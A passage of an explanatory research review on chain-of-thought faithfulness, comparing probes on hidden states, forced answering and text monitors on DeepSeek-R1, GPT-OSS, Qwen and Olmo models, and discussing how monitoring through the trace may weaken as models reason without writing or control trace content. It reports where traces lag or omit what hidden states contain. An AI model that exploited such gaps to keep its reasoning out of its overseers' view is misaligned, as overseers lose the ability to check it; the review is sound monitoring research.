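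The probes were not trained on GPQA, so a low score there could mean that the answer was absent from the hidden states or that the probe had failed to transfer. Averaged over all positions, accuracy on GPQA was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Forced answering needs no training, and for R1 it gave results similar to the probe's, which makes a transfer failure less likely. Transfer failure is a more serious concern for GPT-OSS, because when the two methods disagreed, the forced answer was right more often on GPQA, whereas the probe was right more often on MMLU.

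The comparison with the monitor is also somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled traces while the monitor had only a prompt, which forbade it to solve the question. On MMLU this rule removes the most useful clue, the correct answer, which would be enough to predict most of R1's choices without the trace. A text classifier trained on the same cut traces would show how much of the gap comes from hidden states and how much from training. Han, Kim and Jeon's objection also implies that if the probe's prediction matches the final answer in the middle of a trace, this may only mean that the model is about to write that option.

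### The performativity rate

To put a number on the gap, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the methods improve. They divided each trace into bins of 5% of its length, fitted a smooth quadratic curve to each method's accuracy, and took the difference between the two slopes in each bin. The average difference is the performativity rate. If $P(x)$ is the probe's accuracy at position $x$ in the trace and $M(x)$ is the monitor's, then roughly

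$$R = \left|\,\text{average over } x \text{ of } \bigl(P'(x) - M'(x)\bigr)\right|$$

The average slope of a curve over the whole trace is its final value minus its starting value. So, with $x$ running from 0 to 1, the rate comes down to how much the gap between the two methods shrinks or grows:

$$R \approx \bigl|\,[P(0)-M(0)] - [P(1)-M(1)]\,\bigr|$$

Suppose the probe goes from 85% to 98% and the monitor from 40% to 95%. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 3, and the rate is 0.42. These are the measured rates:

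| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

With R1 on MMLU, the other methods could get the answer at the start of the trace, but the text didn't reveal it until most of the trace was written. On GPQA, R1's text and hidden states became informative together. GPT-OSS shows the same ordering, but its rate on GPQA is still about half its rate on MMLU, so "genuine reasoning", Boppana and colleagues' label for GPQA, fits GPT-OSS less well. GPT-OSS also writes fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier, and the table has no error bars.

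Because the rate depends on change, it doesn't reflect a gap that stays the same. If a monitor trailed the probe by 40 points from the first paragraph to the last, the rate would be 0, the same as if the monitor had matched the probe throughout. Because the rate is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the monitor caught up with the probe or the probe pulled away. The accuracy curves are needed to tell these cases apart.

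The monitor's cautious prompt also raises the rate on MMLU. But the prompt was the same for both sets of questions, so it can't by itself explain why R1's rate was 35 times higher on MMLU than on GPQA.

The rate compares when two outside observers can predict an answer, but it doesn't test whether the model needed the text in between. In their summary of the work, Boppana and colleagues say that by "performative" they don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer, so the trace only has to be useful to the model, and the reward doesn't push the model to write early on that it has settled on an option.

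### Model size and reasoning without writing

If a question is easy because the model can recall the answer, the same question should be harder for a smaller model, and the answer should become readable later in its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four R1-Distill models, all built on Qwen2.5. They left out GPQA because it was so hard for the small models that their answers concentrated on particular letters.

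| Model | Best probe's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the trace |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88.0% |

The probe on the 1.5B model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The probes on the 7B, 14B and 32B models started higher, stayed flat for a long stretch and rose late. The probe on the full R1 reached high accuracy quickly and levelled off. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for the small models, particularly in the first half. Boppana and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the small models' traces were more faithful, because these models had to work the answer out in writing, which made it predictable from the text nearly as early as from the hidden states.

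The models in this table differ in more than size. The full R1 differs from the Qwen models in architecture and pretraining, and it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the distilled models learned from its text. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to work with. Probe training was also unstable. On the 14B model, the probes for most layers failed to decode the answer at all, so the figure for the best layer depends on a few that happened to succeed.

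For the distilled 14B and 32B models, the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half of the trace, while the probe's accuracy rose. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model stopped in the middle of a calculation gives whatever answer looks plausible from that calculation. A small model's forced answer may therefore be a poor predictor of the answer the full trace would reach.

Researchers at OpenAI approached the question of size from the other side, by measuring what models can do with no written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) they used this ability as one proxy for how hard a model is to monitor through its trace. The other proxy was how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. They found that models reason better without writing when the base model, meaning the model before any training to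 reason or to chat, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Some architecture changes had the same effect as lower perplexity, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over the trace. The OpenAI researchers call both proxies imperfect, but expect monitoring through the trace to get harder as models improve.

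This matches the trend across the R1 family. The connection is fairly direct, because forcing an answer before the first word of the trace tests the model's reasoning without writing. If better pretraining makes that first forced answer more accurate, then the answers to more questions will be readable before they appear in the text, as they were for R1 on MMLU.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that perplexity and this ability are correlated. The correlation is across models, and newer models differ from older ones in much besides perplexity. draganover also says that looping, the design of the model that Kirin tested, can increase the ability further, and notes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its base models'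 perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

### Calibration and stopping early

The attention probes on R1 were well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA. The GPT-OSS probe was also well calibrated on MMLU, but the transferred probe was overconfident on GPQA.

Boppana and colleagues used the probe's confidence to stop the model early. They ended the trace at the first point where the probability of any option passed a threshold, and took that option as the answer. The rule differs from the one Zhang and colleagues used, which could stop a trace only at an answer the model had already written. It also changes what counts as success, because the score here is accuracy on the question rather than agreement with the model's final choice. With a threshold of 95%, Boppana and colleagues report these results:

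| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

With a lower threshold of 80%, R1 saved 50% of its tokens on GPQA and kept 97% of its accuracy. The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA "with similar accuracy". The GPQA figure is close to the result at the 95% threshold. Saving 80% on MMLU would require a threshold below 95%, which would probably reduce accuracy by more than the 3.3% lost at 95%.

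The last column makes the losses look smaller than they are. If a model gets 90% of questions right, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy leaves it at 87%, so it gives 13 wrong answers per hundred instead of 10. The apparent gain for R1 on GPQA is about one question out of 157.

One MMLU question, which asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, shows where the loss can come from. The R1 probe's initial prediction was option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had gone through all the options. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed. A rule with a 90% threshold would have stopped the trace before that and returned B. Even when a calibrated probe is highly confident, the next paragraph changes the answer in some cases, and a brief spike above the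 threshold is enough for the rule to end the trace.

Savings this large show that R1 could have stopped much sooner on most MMLU questions and given the same answer. But Boppana and colleagues point out that if only accuracy counts, it can be rational for a model to continue when it is already confident, because the extra text carries no penalty and sometimes catches an error.

### Forecasts that barely change

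Multiple-choice questions suit answer probes because they have only four possible labels, but forecasting questions usually have no list of options. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studies models that predict real events, such as which court will hold a hearing, from a question and a handful of news summaries. Researchers from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the R1 experiments, and Eternis, which trains forecasting models, used forced answering to find out which answer the model would give. They trained probes only to predict whether that answer would be right.

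For forced answering, Eternis-Forecaster 32B was given an empty reasoning block and had to answer immediately. It answered each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning. The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions on the main test set, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set.

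The paper concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins, but the forced and full runs gave the same answer only 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs. In repeated sampling of the smaller 8B model, at most 66% of runs on a question gave the most common answer, and that share fell to 30% as sampling became more random. The comparison is loose because that is a different model, but two full runs of a forecaster may well disagree about as often as a forced run and a full one.

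Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set, and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the model's list of likely candidates, and longer reasoning didn't add it.

The researchers then sorted the 302 test questions by the entropy of the forced pass's probabilities over candidate answers, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and it is 0 if one candidate has all the probability.

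| Spread over candidates | Forced answer right | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

The paper concludes that reasoning helps only in the middle third, but it also adds four points in the highest third. Each third has about a hundred questions, so four points is about four questions, and all of these differences are weak evidence. The sorting is still useful. A simple classifier used the spread and three related measures from the forced pass to decide which questions the model should answer immediately. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning.

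Forecasting resembles MMLU more than GPQA in this respect. The 8B model got 86% to 94% of questions right when the news summaries contained the right answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. The task is mostly finding the answer in the prompt or recalling it, and a model can do either before it writes anything. The result therefore provides little evidence about questions where the answer has to be derived in steps.

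The same dependence on the prompt makes the correctness probes' scores harder to interpret. On the 8B model, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, and a probe late in the trace had 0.756. A probe could get much of that score by detecting whether the articles contain an answer, much as a probe on mathematics problems can detect difficulty. The late probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's own stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.758, but it was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. Attention probes were persistently overconfident on this model, so the researchers achieved this calibration with a covariance probe, which also uses how pairs of features vary together across tokens. Attention probes were well calibrated on R1's MMLU traces, but that evidently isn't true of them in general.

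They also changed the evidence to compare the text with the hidden states, which the R1 experiments did not do. They removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompt, and in 460 of 1,303 cases the model's stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 cases, the reasoning text changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt. Across these and a set of related tests, the shift in a correctness probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the shift in the forecast. For the article removals, the rank correlation between the amount of change in the text and the shift in the forecast was 0.22.

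The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong. Each stated probability was an average of only three runs, so some shifts of 0.05 will be noise, and a trace that didn't change in those cases omitted nothing. The model also usually disclosed its use of planted, misleading evidence. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, the model adopted and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

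## Tasks with known steps, where the answer appears late

On MMLU, GPQA and the forecasting questions, it is hard to say what a model has to work out before it can answer. When a probe finds the answer early, the model may have recalled it or reasoned quickly while reading the question, and the results don't show which. Some researchers therefore generate problems from simple rules that fix every intermediate value, so they know the earliest point at which each value could exist. In the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; what is A?", no hidden state can hold the value of A until the model has read the second equation. Researchers can also make every answer equally common, so they know what a guess would score.

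Generating the problems at random also mostly rules out memorized answers, though less so for small problems. Dalton, who studied addition, searched 2.6 million public records from the later stages of the model's training for the exact sums used in the test. Of the 98 sums tested at each length, the records contained 76 two-digit sums, one four-digit sum and no six-digit sums.

### Parity, cycles and subset sums

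*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines three generated tasks with nine existing benchmarks. In the parity task, the model sees a string of 5 to 100 digits and must decide whether a given digit, such as 2, appears an even or odd number of times. In the cycle task, it sees a list of arrows between labelled points, which form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and must decide whether a path leads from one given point to another. In the subset-sum task, it must find the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without using two neighbours, and give the last digit of that sum. For the list 2, 4, 6, 6, the largest sum is 4 + 6 = 10, using the last 6, so the answer is 0.

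Xu and colleagues ran these tasks on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that they had trained with reinforcement learning on all twelve tasks. The smaller model's traces were about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's. They treat the smaller model as an upper bound on planning, since a model trained on a task should be best able to plan ahead.

Their probe builds on the logit lens, an older technique that sends a hidden state from a middle layer straight through the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's state into a score for every token. Xu and colleagues put a small trained network in between:

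$$\tilde{h} = \text{GeLU}(hA)\,B, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\tilde{h}L)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, a vector of 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-32B. The matrix $A$ reduces it to 256 numbers, GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) transforms each one, and $B$ expands the result back to 5,120. $L$ is the model's own output matrix, which stays fixed while the lens is trained. The lens is low-rank because it passes $h$ through only 256 numbers. Xu and colleagues trained one lens per layer to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not it was right.

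On all three generated tasks, the lens was close to chance at the start of the trace, and on parity it stayed there almost to the end. In the 7B model, the lens gave the eventual answer an average probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 with three, two and one digits left to count, and 0.97 once the model had counted the last digit. In Qwen3-32B, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same step. On the cycle task, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or gone all the way round a loop.

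The reading of 0.51 with one digit left suggests that the model doesn't look ahead by even one digit, though it could still be keeping count correctly. In Xu and colleagues' example string, 18 of the 41 digits are the digit being counted. In strings like that, the count before the last digit has the same parity as the final count only 56% of the time, so a lens that read the running count perfectly would still predict the final answer little better than chance. Xu and colleagues did not probe for the running count.

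A low score could also mean that the lens is bad at extracting the answer. It uses one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues got almost nothing from single tokens on MMLU, where an attention probe did very well. But the generated tasks were also tested without a probe, by having Qwen3-32B answer without reasoning. It was right 46.8% of the time on parity and 45.4% on cycles, where guessing gives 50%, and 8.4% on subset sums, where guessing gives 10%. A better probe is therefore unlikely to find the answer at the start of the trace, because the model can't produce it there.

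By contrast, the lens's accuracy was already well above chance within the first few tokens on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and on CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions such as what trees are more likely to do in a drought. But on almost every task, the best early reading was less accurate than the model's direct answer, which was less accurate than its answer after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough "gist" from pattern matching and that the model has no precise plan.

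The comparison with direct answering only weakly supports that conclusion. A model that answers directly runs all its layers over the opening of the answer and can draw on every earlier token, while the lens reads a single hidden state. The lens would probably do worse than direct answering even if the model had settled on an answer and spread the information over several tokens.

Xu and colleagues also used the lens to predict the length of the trace, and the results show how a probe can seem to detect planning where there is none. The lens did well on parity and subset sums but poorly on cycles. In the first two tasks, a longer input leads to a longer trace, so the lens can predict the trace's length from the input's length alone. In the cycle task, the trace's length depends on how far apart the two points are, which the model determines by following the arrows.

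### One arithmetic problem, equation by equation

Xu and colleagues probed only for the final answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, also probed for every intermediate value. Their problems are short chains of one-digit sums, and three worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write out the steps. All problems of a given type have the same layout, so token 16 of the trace plays the same role in each. This let the researchers train a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, with one output for each of the ten digits. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. If 1 + 2 appeared in training, it never appeared in the test, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the results of particular sums.

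A value counts as readable from the first position where the best layer's probe is more than 90% accurate. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?".

| Text | Probes for B | Probes for A |
|---|---|---|
| The problem itself | At most 50.5% accurate | At most 17.9% accurate |
| A = 1 + B | Below 90% | Below 90% |
| B = 2 + 3 | Below 90% | Below 90% |
| B = 5 | Pass 90% | Below 90% |
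| A = 1 + B | Above 90% at an earlier step | Below 90% |
| A = 1 + 5 | Above 90% at an earlier step | Below 90% |
| A = 6 | Above 90% at an earlier step | Pass 90% |

Each value crosses the threshold a token or two before the model writes it. Kudo and colleagues found the same order in all nine models they tested on this type of problem. Because the readings come so late, each probe may only be detecting the digit the model is about to write. Han and colleagues raise this possibility about answer probes in general.

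A and B differ in a way the 90% threshold doesn't show. For several of the models, the best probe for A before the trace scored 17.8%, probably what a probe gets by always choosing the most common digit. The probes for B scored 50.5% on the same problem text, and 67.4% on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. So the models do part of the one-step sum for B while reading the problem, but do the two-step sum for A only later.

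The models also partly compute sums that the question doesn't require. When the problem included an irrelevant third equation, C = 4 + 5, the probes for C reached 43.7% before the trace, close to the 47.7% for B. During the trace, the probes for B rose to 100%, while those for C never exceeded 23.7%.

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, to test what the final answer depends on. They copied some of Qwen2.5-7B's states from a run on a problem whose answer was 7 into a run on a problem whose answer was 6. If the second run then gives 7, the copied states determine the answer. Copying states from the trace could change the answer, while copying states from the problem text had little effect.

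The dependence was also very local. When the model wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", states copied from "B = 5" mattered, but those copied from "B = 2 + 3" hardly did. Kudo and colleagues infer that the model takes the 5 from its own text instead of adding 2 and 3 again. The partial value of B from the first reading seems to have almost no effect, at least in most of the Qwen models, though it had a weak influence in the other model families.

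Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written chain faithfully reflects the model's computation, but a variant in their appendix limits this conclusion. When the prompt's examples showed no working, Qwen2.5-7B had to write "A = 6" immediately, and it was still right 77.8% of the time. Before the model wrote anything, the probes for A reached 40.8%, compared with 17.9% when the examples showed the steps, and the probes for B reached 69.1%. So the model did more of the calculation while reading when it could not write out the steps. The main experiment therefore shows when the model computes each value if it can write out the steps, but it may be able to compute them earlier.

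### Carries and the model's own answer

Dalton's experiments used ordinary addition, where the hidden intermediate value is the carry. Take 4785 + 2637. The units give 5 + 7 = 12, so the model should write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, so again 2 and carry 1, and the rest works the same way until the result is 7422. For column $i$, counted from the right, with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ and incoming carry $c_i$, the rule is

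$$r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad y_i = r_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor r_i / 10 \rfloor$$

where $y_i$ is the digit to write and $c_{i+1}$ is the carry for the next column.

Dalton worked with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers published the model at several stages of training. The first version had learned from example responses, the second had also trained on preferences between responses, and the final one had also gone through reinforcement learning that rewards checkable right answers. Dalton probed the first and the final version and found similar accuracy:

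| Probe and position | Always guessing the commoner label | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry, end of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the trace | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Outgoing carry, end of the prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Outgoing carry, two-thirds through the trace | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Result digit, end of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

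These scores are averages over the model's 32 layers. The carries are moderately readable at the end of the prompt and hardly readable two-thirds of the way through the trace. The probes were trained on only 192 problems for the first version and 125 for the final one, while each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. More data might have raised all the scores. Pushing the hidden states along the carry probes' direction did not move the model towards the answer that a changed carry would give.

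To find out what the model itself would answer, Dalton used forced answering. On 100 sums, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers, the accuracy was as follows when each version continued from its own trace:

| Where the trace was cut | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 99% | 98% |
| Two-thirds of the way through | 19% | 17% |
| Just before the final answer | 89% | 95% |

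The models could do these sums almost perfectly without reasoning, but their accuracy fell in the middle of the trace and recovered near the end. A larger test with four-digit and six-digit numbers found the same U shape. Dalton gave each of the three versions the traces written by all three, and counted an answer as stable from the first cut after which every forced answer was right. In any combination of writer, reader and problem length, at most 18.8% of runs had reached a stable right answer halfway through the trace, and at most 44.4% had done so 80% of the way through.

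If a trace stops partway through 4785 + 2637, the last things written may be a 12, a 2 and a carried 1, while the answer begins with 7, from a column the trace hasn't reached. Dalton suggests that such unfinished work shifts the model's output towards the partial results, even while its hidden states still contain enough information for the full answer. The experiment doesn't establish this, and Dalton lists other explanations for the recovery, such as the model redoing the sum or checking an answer it had earlier. Some of the errors may also come from the sudden request for a result in the middle of a calculation.

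A measure that records only when the answer becomes stable gives a late result for both parity and these additions, but for different reasons. Qwen3-32B can't solve parity problems without writing, so there is no answer to find before the end of the trace. Olmo could solve most of these additions before it wrote anything, but starting to work made its answer unstable.

### How a readable value and the model's preference come apart

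A probe and the model's output read the same hidden states in different ways. The researcher chooses the probe's weights to find one particular quantity. The model's output depends on weights that its own training fixed, and they respond to everything that affects the next token. The model's preference between two answers $y$ and $y'$ is its answer margin, the difference between their log probabilities:

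$$m = \ln p(y) - \ln p(y')$$

A positive margin means that the model favors $y$. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first reflects the partial result the model has just written, and the second reflects the full answer. A probe with weights (0, 2) reads only the second number. The model's margin has weights (1, 0.5), so it depends mostly on the first.

| Point in the trace | Hidden state | Probe's probability for the right answer | Model's margin | Model's probability for the right answer |
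|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the calculation | (−2, 1.5) | 95% | −1.25 | 22% |
| After the last column | (2, 1.5) | 95% | 2.75 | 94% |

The probe gives the same output at both points, and it correctly detects that the information is present. But a model stopped at the first point would give the other answer.

Real models show this gap too. In Kudo and colleagues' experiments, when Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often found the correct value at an earlier step. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can recover both the model's output and the correct result, even when the two differ, and that comparing them is one way to detect that the model is about to make a mistake.

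Probes can also fail when the model is able to answer. In Dalton's tests, probes at the end of the prompt predicted the result digit no better than chance, although the model could immediately give the right answer for most of the sums. The probes may have had too few examples, or the model may work out each digit only as it begins to write the answer.

Researchers can also test whether the information in a hidden state is usable by putting the state back into the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports inserting hidden states from a model's reasoning trace into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the states recovered the answer for Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

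### What separates these tasks from recall questions

Boppana and colleagues found R1's answers to MMLU questions readable from the first paragraph, while the answers to parity and cycle problems appear at the last step. The answer appears late when a problem has more steps that depend on one another than the model can do before it writes anything. Recalling a fact takes few such steps. When a model counts through 41 digits, each step depends on the result of the one before, and if the model can't do them all internally, it has to write intermediate results in the text.

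*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth, a property of a model's architecture, as the length of the longest computation that the network can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written text. The paper calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A model can't do a computation longer than its limit without such steps, but the limit doesn't show that it can do every shorter one.

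Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B fit this account. The last column comes from a test in which they let the model skip its reasoning if the lens was confident within the first five tokens.

| Task | Guessing | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Questions where the model skipped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | 0% |
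| Subset sum | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% | 0% |
| MATH, as multiple choice | 20% | 39.3% | 97.7% | 0% |
| MMLU | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 12.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 16.2% |

Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points across all twelve tasks, but it saved little because the model skipped its reasoning on only 2.8% of questions. On QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, the model was right 92.6% of the time without reasoning, yet the lens's confidence was high enough to skip reasoning on only 3.2% of questions. So a model may be able to answer without reasoning even when a probe at the start of its trace can't read the answer with confidence.

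Models differ in how many steps they can do internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, that had to find a person's birth year by first following a link to someone born in the same year. With three possible answers, the best of these models were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved most of the two-step sums in the test by Kudo and colleagues without writing the steps, so the kind of step matters as well as the number.

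The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning is growing, though more slowly than their overall ability. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this length by how long the task takes a human. It finds that the length doubles about half as fast as in an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning, where it doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A probe may find a task's answer only late in a 7B model's trace but early in a much stronger model's, so results on these tasks may not apply to models the researchers didn't test.

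## Why a readable answer may not be a settled one

On MMLU, an attention probe can often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer from hidden states in the first paragraph of the trace, but this doesn't show that the model has already decided. A probe trained on final answers learns to estimate how likely each answer is, given the hidden states so far. The estimate for an answer can be high because the model has settled on it, or because the remaining reasoning will very probably lead to it.

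### What an ideal forecast looks like

Imagine a perfect probe whose output $\Phi_t$ is the true probability that the trace will end with option B, given everything the model has generated up to step $t$, written $\mathcal{F}_t$. Such a forecast has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = \Phi_t$$

A perfect probe's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next step, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were higher, the current forecast would already be higher too. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, apply this property to forecasts of whether a reasoning model's final answer will be right, and the same argument applies to forecasts of which option it will choose.

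Suppose the forecast for B is 95% and the model is about to check its work. Nine times out of ten the check passes and the forecast rises to 99%. One time out of ten the check finds a problem and the forecast drops to 59%. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, which matches the forecast before the check. Of every 100 traces, about five end with another answer, and about four of those five include a failed check. In most traces, though, the curve barely moves because the check was likely to pass, so a researcher looking at it might wrongly think the check did nothing.

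A forecast of 95% means that five traces in a hundred end with a different answer. The forecast has to fall to zero in those five, so it drops to 50% or below in at least five of the hundred. It does so in at most ten, because at least half of the traces that fall that far end with a different answer. So only five to ten traces would show an obvious change of course, even if the later reasoning were essential in all hundred.

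The martingale property applies to the probability of one fixed option. The probability of whichever option is leading tends to rise as information comes in, so a rising accuracy curve like R1's on GPQA is compatible with a perfect probe.

Real probes are only approximations. Letting the model continue many times from the same point and counting the answers gives a more direct estimate of the distribution of final answers. *Forking Fast* (2026) does this along a fixed trace and reports that the distribution usually hardly changes for long stretches, then jumps suddenly, sometimes after a single token. Models' stated confidence is a less reliable forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that language models tend to move further towards what they already favoured, so their later changes of belief can be predicted from their earlier beliefs.

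### The forecast and the answer available now

Zhou and colleagues compare the forecast with the answer the model would give if stopped. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that a forced answer at step $t$ is right, and let $\Phi_t$ now be the probability that the final answer will be right. Two traces can both have $\Phi_t$ at 50% while $\pi_t$ is 75% in one and 25% in the other. Stopping would help in the first case and hurt in the second, and a probe that estimates only $\Phi_t$ can't distinguish them. The exact relation is

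$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \,\Big|\, \mathcal{F}_t\Bigr]$$

where $b_s$ is the expected change in $\pi$ at step $s$. If the remaining reasoning is expected to raise the accuracy of the forced answer by 25 points, the forced answer is now 25 points less accurate than the forecast.

Zhou and colleagues tested how often a model loses a right answer by continuing to reason, using the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on MATH problems. They found 379 points where the model would have been right if forced to answer immediately, and let it continue four times from each. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the right answer. Across all 379 points, continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. An ideal rule that knew the right answers and stopped each trace at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, although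 it would have saved 39% of the tokens.

At 90 of these points, they then inserted a sentence that announced an earlier mistake and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right in 32.2% of cases and gave the inserted answer in 64.4%. When it could keep reasoning, it ended up right in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A perfect correctness probe would have stayed near 94%, even though the model needed the later text to get back to the right answer.

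The test is artificial because the model did not write the mistake, and an answer forced right after a sentence that names an answer is likely to repeat that answer. Similarly, in Dalton's additions, stopping in the middle of a calculation produced partial results. But one such case is enough to show that a high, flat forecast doesn't imply that the reasoning does nothing.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, come close to inferring that a readable answer is a settled one. They found that 52% to 88% of the tokens in reasoning traces come after the answer is recoverable from a partial trace, and describe the answer as already determined by then. Part of their evidence is that a model restarted from an early point and left to continue freely often reaches the correct answer. Because a free continuation includes more reasoning, its success shows that the outcome was predictable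 but doesn't show that the model could have reached it without that reasoning.

Agreement between forced answers isn't a reliable sign of a settled answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tests the rule of stopping a model once its forced answers agree. Across 684 traces from two models on three benchmarks, the answers came to agree in all but five, half the time within the first tenth of the trace. The agreed answer was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model ran to completion. The researchers also forced answers from the same points using two different wordings. Both wordings produced correct answers about equally often, but early in a trace the answer depended on the wording, which it shouldn't if the model already held a single mistaken answer.

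### The candidate about to be written

A probe may also succeed because it picks up the words the model is about to write. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) describes two ways a hidden state could predict later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only later. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features the model needs for the current token happen to be the ones it will need later. The paper found little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead in Gemma 2. Features linked to pre-caching contributed less to those predictions than those the model used for the current token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

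When a trace works through four options, the model's hidden state just before it writes "C" has to contain whatever the model needs to write "C", whether or not C ends up as the answer. If C does end up as the answer, a probe that detects only the next option to be written will count as having predicted the final answer.

Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states. One predicts the imminent mention $M_t$, the candidate that the model names next, and the other predicts the final answer $F$. To separate the two, they chose tokens where $M_t$ and $F$ differ, so a probe that detects only the next mention can do well on $M_t$ but not on $F$.

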